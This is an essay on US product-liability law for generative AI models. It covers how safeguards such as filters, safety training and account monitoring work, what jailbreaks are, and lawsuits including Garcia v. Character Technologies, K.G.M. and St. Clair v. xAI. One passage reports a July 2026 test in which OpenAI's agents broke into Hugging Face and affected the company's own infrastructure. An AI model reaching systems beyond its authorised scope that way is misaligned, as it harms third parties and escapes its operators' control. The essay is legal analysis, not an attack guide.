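# Reasonable alternative design and jailbreak-resistant generative models

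## Design defects, model safeguards and jailbreaks

Product liability is the branch of American law that governs when a company must pay for injuries its products cause. It is mostly state law and developed around physical goods such as cars and bottled drinks. Injured people and their families now bring such claims against developers of generative models, which produce text, images or computer code on request and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers fit these models with safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some users bypass the safeguards with specially crafted input, known as a jailbreak. If a user does this and someone is hurt, the injured person may argue that the developer designed the product badly. In most states, that person must show that a safer, practicable design was available, or at least has a stronger case by showing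 it.

### The three kinds of defect

In the nineteenth century a person could generally sue the seller of a harmful product only if the two had a contract. Cars led courts to abandon that rule, as the law professor Catherine Sharkey recounts in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After MacPherson v. Buick, a driver could sue the manufacturer directly, and so could a pedestrian hit by the car. The pedestrian's right to sue is relevant to chatbots because a person harmed with a chatbot's help may never have used it.

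MacPherson rested on negligence, so liability depended on whether the manufacturer had taken reasonable care. This approach worked poorly for mass-produced goods, because a customer hurt by an exploding bottle could seldom prove what had gone wrong inside the bottling plant. Courts began to hold manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, a rule known as strict liability. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included the rule in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement summarizes state law and does not bind courts, but most states have followed it on this point. Section 402A, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a seller liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care".

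According to Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials, even under strict liability the injured person has to prove a defect, a causal link and a loss, and products that work exactly as they should can still hurt people. A driver who crashes a car with no defect into a shop has no claim against the carmaker merely because the car did the damage.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (1998) sorts product defects into three kinds, with a separate standard for each. A manufacturing defect is a fault in how one unit was made, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every unit shares it. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk the seller should have foreseen.

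Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma, a 2007 Texas Supreme Court decision excerpted by CALI, shows why the distinction between manufacturing and design defects matters. The rear axle of a nearly new pickup truck came loose. The owner said this made him crash, while Ford said the crash had knocked the axle loose. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because the judge had asked the jury only whether some "condition" made the truck unreasonably dangerous, not whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Under that instruction, the jurors might have based their verdict on the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. The court added that a product's failure alone does not generally prove a defect.

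Design defect is the natural theory for a claim over a jailbroken model's harmful answer. The argument that the answer is a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended a refusal, looks weak. Users of the same hosted service generally reach the same trained model behind the same filters, so there is no bad unit to compare with a good one. Chance plays a part in how a model composes its answers, and the same request may be refused one day and answered the next, but that variation is part of the design. A failure-to-warn claim is also difficult, because a user who sought dangerous help hardly needed to be told it was dangerous, and the person that user injured would never have read the warning. Still, lawyers rarely rely on one theory. In Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents of a California teenager brought after his suicide, the *First Amended Complaint* lists both design defect and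 failure to warn, each in strict liability and in negligence.

For design claims, strict liability and negligence have become similar. A court can compare a cracked bottle with the bottler's own design. When the design itself is challenged, the court needs an outside comparison, and the obvious one is what the maker could have done instead, which is very nearly the question of reasonable care. Sharkey describes how courts accordingly moved design cases away from strict liability and towards weighing a design's risks against its benefits. The 1998 Restatement went further and included a "reasonable alternative design" in its definition of a design defect, though how many states require one is disputed. Applying this law to a hosted model also assumes that the model is a "product", which is disputed too.

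### One request through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that belong to its developer or another provider, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone, without the developer's filters. Hosting lets the developer put several safeguards between a question and its answer, which differ mainly in how much of the exchange each can take into account.

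A request may first pass through an input filter, a separate classifier that checks it before the model begins to answer. OpenAI's image generator has one that checks all text and images submitted to it and blocks generation if any of them break the rules. An input filter works well when the wording of a request reveals its purpose, but it has no basis for blocking a harmless-looking question that will produce a harmful reply. This is because it never has access to the model's output, as noted in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report on a filter for answers.

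A model's developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, which can leave it able to produce harmful material. A later stage trains it on people's judgements about which of several answers is better, and this teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages in full. The model responds to the conversation so far, not just the latest message, and it can decline outright or answer only the safe part. But refusal is a learned tendency rather than a rule written in code, and the model may still have the knowledge behind the refused answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, calls safety training the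 first line of defence but judges it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It adds that separate input and output classifiers are now standard for the most advanced models.

The output filter checks the model's answer, sometimes while it is still being written, and can catch harmful content that the model has let through. *HaloGuard 2.0* scores each token (a word or part of a word) for the probability that the response has become harmful, so that the system can cut the text off partway through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks, and a slower model trained for safety reasoning then decides whether to block the response. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity. If these suggest that harmful content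 is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check confirms or rules this out.

Even a perfect check of a single answer can miss the harm, because a user may assemble something dangerous from pieces that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts. Account monitoring is meant to catch this by looking at patterns in a person's behaviour over time, including repeated attempts at something forbidden. According to OpenAI, accounts that pass certain risk thresholds may go to closer automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, after which the company can restrict, suspend or ban them. However, the user may already have the answer by the time a reviewer looks at the account.

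Developers can vary these layers without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. The version for general use has additional safeguards for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Developers can also vary how strict a layer is. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests as a margin of safety, and made that margin wider than on earlier models. A lawyer in a design case would look for choices like these, since the developer could have made each of them differently.

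### Jailbreaks and two neighbouring failures

Not all developers use "jailbreak" in the same sense. In its robustness tests, OpenAI uses it for prompts designed to get around the model's refusal training, and it runs those tests with the production filters off. Anthropic uses it for unusual prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards, which include the filters. If a prompt defeats the training but the output filter blocks the answer, it is a jailbreak in OpenAI's narrower sense, even though no harmful help reaches the user. The wider sense is more useful for a lawsuit, because nobody can sue over an answer that a filter stopped. In that sense, a jailbreak is input crafted to make a model give help that its safeguards, taken together, are meant to withhold.

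Peláez-González and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to three gaps in safety training, though they acknowledge that researchers still understand the causes poorly. First, models are trained to be both helpful and harmless, and some requests bring those aims into conflict. Second, safety training covers far less ground than the text the model first learned from, so the model has not been taught to refuse some dangerous material. Third, even where it has been taught to refuse, it may have seen too few examples to keep refusing when the wording changes.

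Developers do not expect to close these gaps completely. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) observed in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that models of this type rarely have any theoretical guarantee of safe output. OpenAI thinks any model built on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests with little or no change. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find. If that is right, a court can infer little from the mere fact that somebody jailbroke a model, much as the Texas court could infer little from the loose axle.

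A safeguard can fail in ordinary use, without anyone attempting a jailbreak. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response to the Raine family's August 2025 lawsuit. The spokesperson said that the company's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the safety training "may degrade". Risk can also build up so gradually that no single message reveals it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one response, which combines short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations into later ones with training to use such context. In the company's own tests on long single conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving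 danger to other people.

In a claim of that sort, the developer cannot say that the user broke through a barrier, because the user was using the product as the developer intended when the safeguard weakened. The alternative design might also be different, perhaps paying closer attention to context over time, whereas a jailbreak case might call for filters that withstand deliberate trickery. The two kinds of case can be hard to tell apart. Someone who rephrases a refused question once may only be trying to be understood, and it won't always be clear from the text alone whether a tenth attempt reflects confusion or an effort to get around the safeguard.

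An attack on the developer's own computers is further removed from jailbreaking. A thief who copies a model's parameters from the company's servers has not used prompts to get around its safeguards, and can then run the model without the hosted filters. The remedy is computer security, which OpenAI treats under a separate heading covering access controls, network isolation and protection against theft of the model. According to the OECD's summary, the US standards agency NIST also lists misuse separately from supply chain attacks in its catalogue of attacks on generative AI.

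A real incident from July 2026 belongs near this end of the range, although it involved no outside thief and no customer had got past a refusal. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the activity also affected parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The production safeguards were down as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The Restatement judges a product as it stood "at the time of sale or distribution", so a design claim does not easily fit a test that a company ran on its own systems. Negligence would better suit a complaint that the company ran the test carelessly.

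### The running example

A simple hypothetical case separates the legal questions from these related issues. A developer offers the public an assistant as a hosted model. A user with an ordinary account asks for help with something dangerous, and the assistant refuses. The user keeps trying in different ways until the assistant helps. With that help, the user injures a third person, who has never used the assistant and who sues the developer. Nobody broke into the developer's systems or retrained the model, and the argument does not depend on exactly what the user asked for.

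Injured third parties have already sued OpenAI. On September 2, 2026, teachers, students and a principal who were present at the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), they say OpenAI could have prevented the attack by telling the police about the suspect's messages with ChatGPT. They also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies the claims. On the plaintiffs' account, then, the monitoring detected the danger, but people failed to act on it. In Florida, a woman has sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it.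 Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

As reported, neither dispute depends on a user having kept prompting until the model stopped refusing. The running example does, and it leaves open several facts that could change the result. The user may have persisted for ten minutes or three weeks, and may have invented the jailbreak or copied it from a stranger. An output filter may have missed the answer, or the developer may never have installed one. The account monitoring may have flagged the user days before. Whatever the facts, the injured person starts with proof that the safeguards failed once, and then has to criticize their design by identifying another one the developer should have used.

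## Whether a model's safeguards count as product design

The injured person in the running example wants to argue about the assistant's filters and monitoring, and about better ones the developer could have used. A court will reach that argument only if four things hold:

1. The assistant is a product, or the claim is of a kind, such as negligence, that does not depend on the label.
2. The complaint concerns how the developer designed the assistant, not ideas that the assistant expressed.
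3. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post, does not block the claim.
4. The First Amendment, which limits the power of courts as well as legislatures to penalize speech, does not block it either.

Higher courts have given little guidance on whether a chatbot's safeguards count as product design. The most helpful rulings come from trial courts, with one in Florida on a role-playing chatbot and several in Los Angeles on social media.

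### Product or service

Section 402A does not define "product", but its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but extends the term to other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software does not fit this definition neatly. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which leaves it unclear whether strict liability extends to language models.

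The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and killed himself less than a year after downloading the app, moments after a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character asked him to "come home". She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

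In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The Florida court found that other trial courts had split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California judge considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state found that particular functions of several platforms resembled tangible property closely enough to support a product claim. The Florida court also considered Brookes v. Lyft, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The judge there treated the app as a product because the claim arose from the app and not from any idea in it. The Garcia court adopted the same distinction, holding that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

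People used Character.AI through a phone app or a web browser, so the ruling covers a hosted model. It also bears on the argument that only the app around a model, with its menus and settings, is a product. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying language model as a component, and that the model's humanlike manner made the finished app defective. The court let that theory proceed too. Safety training is part of the model, so on that reasoning it could be as much a part of the product as a separate filter.

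Florida law also helps someone like the victim in the running example, who never used the assistant, because the state's supreme court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in West v. Caterpillar Tractor (1976).

If a court decides that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims fail, but a negligence claim can still proceed and can include the argument about a safer design. The Garcia court found that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Duty is harder to establish when a user's crime is the immediate cause of the injury, as in the Florida State University case.

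### Defects in the app, ideas within it

The Florida court's distinction comes from older cases about books and games, in which courts refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, even when a plaintiff blamed them for a killing. In Wilson v. Midway Games, a mother said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

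In her complaint, Garcia objected to the sexual nature of some conversations and to what the characters had said about suicide, which the court classed as content. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms, which the court classed as design choices. The court accepted that conversations may have been what ultimately harmed the boy, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

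That reasoning may favor plaintiffs too much. Every answer a model gives depends on the model's design, so if that were enough to avoid the exception for ideas and expressions, little of the exception would remain. The mother in Wilson could also have said that the violent scenes were possible only because of the game's design. A later court that wants to keep the exception will need to require a closer connection between the particular design choice and the injury.

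No later stage of the case tested this distinction, because the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports the settlement and describes the product question as still open when the claims went forward. The law professor Eric Goldman warned when the ruling came out that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope. He also pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that they encourage more lawyers to file.

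### The social media trials

A Los Angeles case separates design from content more strictly. A young woman known in court papers as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had led her to use them compulsively from the age of six. The features she blamed included infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*.

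Meta argued before trial that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content that other people had made. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the argument in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). Kuhl reasoned that a feature that drives someone to keep watching may itself cause harm, even if the content is harmful too. K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling hurt her, and a jury would have to decide whether the feature or the content was to blame.

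The K.G.M. jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, puts the award at $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Jurors had heard that they could hold the companies liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was "part of the design or operation" of the platforms, according to *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

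On June 9, 2026, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026), and noted that the jury had received repeated instructions not to consider content. Both companies were still contesting the verdict in mid-July, as So (2026) reported in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*.

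The verdict helps the plaintiff in the running example less than the headlines might suggest, because it was a negligence verdict and did not decide whether a platform is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should treat platform features as products, describes courts as still undecided on that question. More importantly, the test that K.G.M.'s claims passed would defeat many claims about a jailbroken model. Infinite scroll can keep a teenager awake whatever the videos show, but dangerous instructions injure people because of what they contain. A jury told to disregard the content of the assistant's answer would have almost nothing left to decide.

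### Section 230 and a model's own words

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. The protection covers decisions about what to remove, so it generally applies when a platform fails to filter its users' posts.

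Meta argued in K.G.M. that Section 230 applied because other people's videos were the real source of the harm. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that the company repeated the argument after trial, saying that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms. Judge Kuhl answered that a claim does not become a publishing claim merely because the injury would not have happened without somebody's content. Kuhl accepted, however, that Section 230 bars claims based on some features, and addressed which ones in a separate ruling in July 2024.

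A plaintiff suing over a chatbot can argue more directly that nobody else provided the content. Ashley St. Clair makes this argument in her suit against Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualized images of her made by its chatbot Grok. Her complaint describes whatever Grok generates as "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. The statute's definition of a content provider supports her, since it includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

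The developer can reply that the user is the real author. This argument is stronger in a jailbreak case than in most, because the user worked to extract an answer that the developer was trying to withhold. A user may also supply much of the material, such as a photograph to alter or a document to rewrite, and an assistant that quotes a web page is passing on someone else's words. But the phrase "in part" allows for two authors. Where the user asked a question and the model composed the dangerous answer, Section 230 looks like the weaker of the developer's two federal defences.

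### The First Amendment defence

Character Technologies relied on the stronger one. In its motion to dismiss, which AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* discusses, the company cited a long line of cases in which courts threw out negligence and product claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech. For this second argument, the company did not have to show that a chatbot has rights of its own. The Florida district court noted in passing that a chatbot has none because it is not a person.

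The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller in an earlier case could assert its customers' rights. But it said it was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have received constitutional protection, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

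The court looked to Justice Barrett's concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate content. Barrett wrote that when people program an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which posts qualify, because perhaps no human has then chosen to exclude a particular view. The Florida court thought Character.AI's output was more like the second situation.

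Garcia had gone further, arguing that the chatbot acts as a parrot, predicting responses without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The free-speech group FIRE thinks the court moved too fast. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if AI output has no protection, the government will have almost limitless power over what these systems may tell people, and private litigants will be able to use lawsuits to suppress views they dislike.

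FIRE is surely right that some output must be protected. A state law forbidding chatbots to criticize the governor would be censorship, whether or not the model understood its criticisms, because people would lose access to them. Garcia does not rule out such protection. The court declined to decide the question on thin arguments, and a developer with better ones can raise the defence again. Better arguments would not guarantee a win, since the Constitution does not protect some categories of speech, such as incitement, and allows some restrictions on the rest.

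### A filter defined by what it blocks

Age checks are easy to classify as product design. A court can decide that an app should have confirmed its users' ages without reading any conversations, and the same check works whatever the chatbot talks about. An output filter is harder to classify because specifying one requires listing what the model may not say.

A developer can base a speech defence on this. The victim was injured through words, and the victim's proposed improvement would suppress those words. To find the design defective, jurors would have to decide which answers a reasonable developer suppresses, and every developer that read the verdict would have a reason to suppress more. Much of the burden would fall on people with lawful questions about chemistry or computer security. On this view, "missing filter" is a new name for the complaint that courts rejected in the video game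 cases, and the K.G.M. rulings do not help the victim, because Kuhl upheld claims about features that do harm whatever the content.

The plaintiff's reply is that a filter is a safety component, and that any safety device has to be described partly by the hazard it guards against, which here is text. That argument is not enough by itself, because the Constitution gives text a protection that it does not give to sparks or sharp edges. The facts of a jailbreak case make it stronger. The assistant in the running example refused at first, which shows that its developer had already decided it should not give this kind of help. The court can therefore use the developer's list of forbidden answers instead of drawing up its own, and ask only whether the safeguard was reasonably well built.

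Barrett's distinction then works against the developer. If the company made an expressive choice, it was to leave this answer out, and the jailbroken answer contradicts that choice, so the company can hardly defend the answer as its own message. The remaining argument is the users' right to receive speech, which the Florida court allowed a company to assert. That right deserves weight where a stricter filter would block many legitimate requests, as Anthropic's deliberately broad cybersecurity classifiers do to some extent. It deserves much less weight when the user is seeking help to hurt another person.

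Garcia gives the safety-component view a little direct support. The court counted the allegation that users could not exclude indecent content as one about design, and a tool for excluding such content is a filter defined by what it blocks. But the court listed this allegation alongside those about age checks and reporting tools without discussing the difference, so a later judge could easily treat the point as undecided.

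The reply is weaker where the developer never prohibited the answer. The jury would then be writing the rule as well as judging how well the product enforced it, which is much closer to the censorship that FIRE fears. Awkwardly, a developer that adopted few rules would have a better speech defence than one that adopted many and enforced them imperfectly. Lawyers can avoid some of the difficulty by arguing that the assistant let one account keep trying after dozens of refusals, or that nobody acted when monitoring flagged the user. To decide those claims, a court would have to say much less about which answers are acceptable.

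### The cases against OpenAI and xAI

The largest group of chatbot design claims is in California. Families and users sued OpenAI in several counties, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and caused psychological harm and, in some cases, death. The lawyers seeking to combine the cases emphasized features such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to flatter users. K.G.M. had framed her claims in much the same way, but these lawyers also complained that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and failed to recognize distress. Those complaints are harder to separate from what ChatGPT said.

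Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. OpenAI supported coordination, while the parents in Raine v. OpenAI opposed it. The order covered twelve cases, now known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. It paused all of them until a trial judge was assigned and barred further proceedings on pleading challenges in the meantime. A court would normally decide whether ChatGPT could be a product when ruling on those challenges, as the Florida court did for Character.AI. The February order did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, despite the proceeding's name.

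California's Judicial Council has since ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

In a related federal suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to treat the family's parallel case in state court as a ground for dismissal, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether a model's safeguards count as product design.

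St. Clair v. X.AI would test the filter argument more directly, because Ashley St. Clair objects to images that Grok should not have produced. She sued in New York on January 15, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she alleges the chatbot altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked. Her claims include defective design, a manufacturing defect and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

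The case moved to federal court almost at once, and much of the reported fighting has been about which court should hear it. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, saying that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. By August 2026 it was asking the Texas court to let that suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Other women have brought a proposed class action over Grok deepfakes in California, where a federal judge has refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

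## The legal tests and who must prove a safer design

Even if a court accepts that an assistant is a product and that its safeguards are part of its design, the injured person must still meet the state's test for a design defect. States differ on whether that test requires proof of a safer design, and in California the developer may have to justify the design it chose.

### Section 2(b) of the Restatement

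Under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, the injured person must prove that the product posed foreseeable risks, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided them, and that "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe". Toke (1996), analysing a draft of the rule in *Restatement (Third) of Torts and Design Defectiveness in American Products Liability Law*, adds that the alternative must have been available at the time of sale and financially practical.

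The words "not reasonably safe" matter because almost any product could be a little safer. Jurors compare the two designs overall, and the section's official comment f lets them consider factors such as the likelihood and seriousness of the foreseeable harm, the instructions and warnings, and consumers' expectations, including those that advertising created. They may also consider how the alternative would have affected production costs, the product's lifespan, maintenance, repair and appearance, and the range of products on offer. The drafters plainly had machines in mind, and for a hosted assistant the nearest equivalents are probably computing costs, slower answers and over-refusal.

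Toke explains that an alternative design is not reasonable if it would have prevented the claimant's injury but exposed other people to equal or greater danger. A filter that blocked every question about poisons might stop a poisoner, but it would also block questions from a parent whose child had just swallowed something.

Comment f does not require expert testimony in every case. If a toymaker sews hard plastic buttons loosely onto a stuffed animal and a small child chokes on one, jurors can see for themselves that a safer toy was possible. A product already on the market can also serve as the alternative. That might help a victim who complains that the developer had no output filter when its competitors did. A complaint that the developer trained its filter badly, or set it too leniently, would almost certainly need an expert.

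Comment e makes a narrow exception for designs that might be so dangerous and of so little use that a court could condemn them as manifestly unreasonable, even if no safer version was possible. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who served as the Restatement's Reporters (its principal drafters), say in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they added this comment under pressure from critics. The two had worried that courts would decide whether whole categories of product, such as alcohol, should be on sale. No court relied on the comment in the next ten years, and Iowa's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a trampoline. A general-purpose assistant is also a poor candidate for the exception because it has many legitimate uses, though a tool built only to make sexual images of real people without their consent would be a better one.

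Section 3 of the Restatement also lets a plaintiff prove a defect without showing an alternative design when a product malfunctions. If the wings fall off a new aircraft in normal flight, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself, as long as such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes were not solely responsible. The victim in the running example would struggle to use this rule, because jailbreaks happen to well-defended models as well as carelessly defended ones, and the user worked to cause this one.

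### California's two tests

California makes it easier for injured people to win. Under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), they can win by meeting either of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The second is a version of the risk-utility test, which California lawyers call risk-benefit. The injured person shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

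Keating (2024), in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, explains how far this departs from ordinary negligence. The injured person does not have to offer an alternative design. Jurors may also judge the product by what is known at trial, whereas the Restatement limits them to what was knowable at the time of sale. By Keating's count, courts in at least eight states have followed Barker.

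The California court put the burden on makers because they hold most of the technical evidence about their own designs. That reasoning applies with some force to a hosted model, because the developer has the red-teaming results, filter settings and logs, while the victim may have only a transcript that the police found on someone's laptop.

The same court narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a case about how well a car had protected its driver in a crash. It reserved the test for cases where everyday experience lets users conclude that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions. Drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, but not how its frame should bend in a particular collision. The driver in *Soule* wanted experts to tell jurors what a fully informed consumer would expect, but the court said this evidence belonged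 under the risk-benefit test.

The trial judge therefore first decides whether the consumer expectations test applies to the product, and in a borderline case may leave that question to the jury, according to California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. It is hard to predict when the test will apply. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), a California appeal court thought that drivers might well have minimum expectations about an air bag that failed to inflate in a frontal collision. Twerski and Henderson cite two other California air bag appeals with similar facts, in which one court allowed the test and the other upheld a refusal to use it.

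The facts of Harcourt v. Tesla (2026) are closer to a jailbreak. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her new Tesla, and her two-year-old son climbed in, started the car and hit her with it. Harcourt gave up the risk-benefit theory before trial and relied only on consumer expectations. According to Notice Registry, a court-records service, the court reasoned that ordinary drivers have no settled expectations about such an unusual misuse, or about how Tesla's novel safety systems should respond to it. That left her with no claim for a jury to decide, so she lost.

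### Alternatives as a factor, and as a statutory requirement

Connecticut's Supreme Court declined to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design in Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool (1997), a case about injuries from industrial hand tools. Jurors there apply ordinary consumer expectations to simple products. For complex products, they weigh risks and benefits to decide what a consumer could reasonably expect, and a safer design is one factor among several. New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled similarly in Vautour v. Body Masters (2001), reasoning that the Restatement's requirement put too heavy a burden on injured people.

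Twerski and Henderson think it makes no sense to treat the existence of a safer design as only one factor in weighing a product's risks and benefits. If the risks outweigh the benefits, they argue, then either the maker should have designed the product more safely or nobody should have sold it. Courts refuse to rule that whole categories of product should not be sold, so the test has to be whether a safer design existed. This logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't settle who should have to produce the evidence. A court could accept the whole argument and still make the developer prove that no safer design was available.

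Texas does not allow this flexibility. Section 82.005 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code requires the claimant to prove a "safer alternative design". The claimant must show that the design would probably have prevented the injury, or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the control of its maker or seller. Courts will need to interpret this timing requirement for a hosted model, because the developer never gives up control of it.

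Texas law is also demanding about evidence. A federal appeals court applying it in Smith v. Louisville Ladder (2001) reversed a jury's verdict because the claimant's expert had never assessed the new risks the proposed ladder might create. An expert who recommended a stricter filter for an assistant would need to have checked what else the filter would block.

### The dispute over the majority rule

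Twerski and Henderson reviewed the law of every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as it stood in early 2009 and classified it as follows.

| Rule | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The injured person must prove a reasonable alternative design | 25 (5 by statute) | Texas, New Jersey, New York, Georgia |
| Either consumer expectations or risk-utility is enough | 11 | California, Connecticut, Florida |
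| Consumer expectations alone | 5 | Kansas, Maryland, Wisconsin |
| Courts say that an alternative design is not essential | 5 | Illinois, New Hampshire, Missouri |
| Unclear | 6 | Pennsylvania, Idaho |

On those figures, slightly fewer than half of the 52 jurisdictions formally required an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson still call the consensus overwhelming, because they give more weight to how courts decide cases than to the tests courts state. Missouri's Supreme Court, for example, has rejected every standard test and tells jurors to decide whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. Yet Missouri claimants with credible evidence of a safer design reach a jury, and those without it generally lose. The two professors found the same pattern almost everywhere, leaving aside cases in which the product had malfunctioned.

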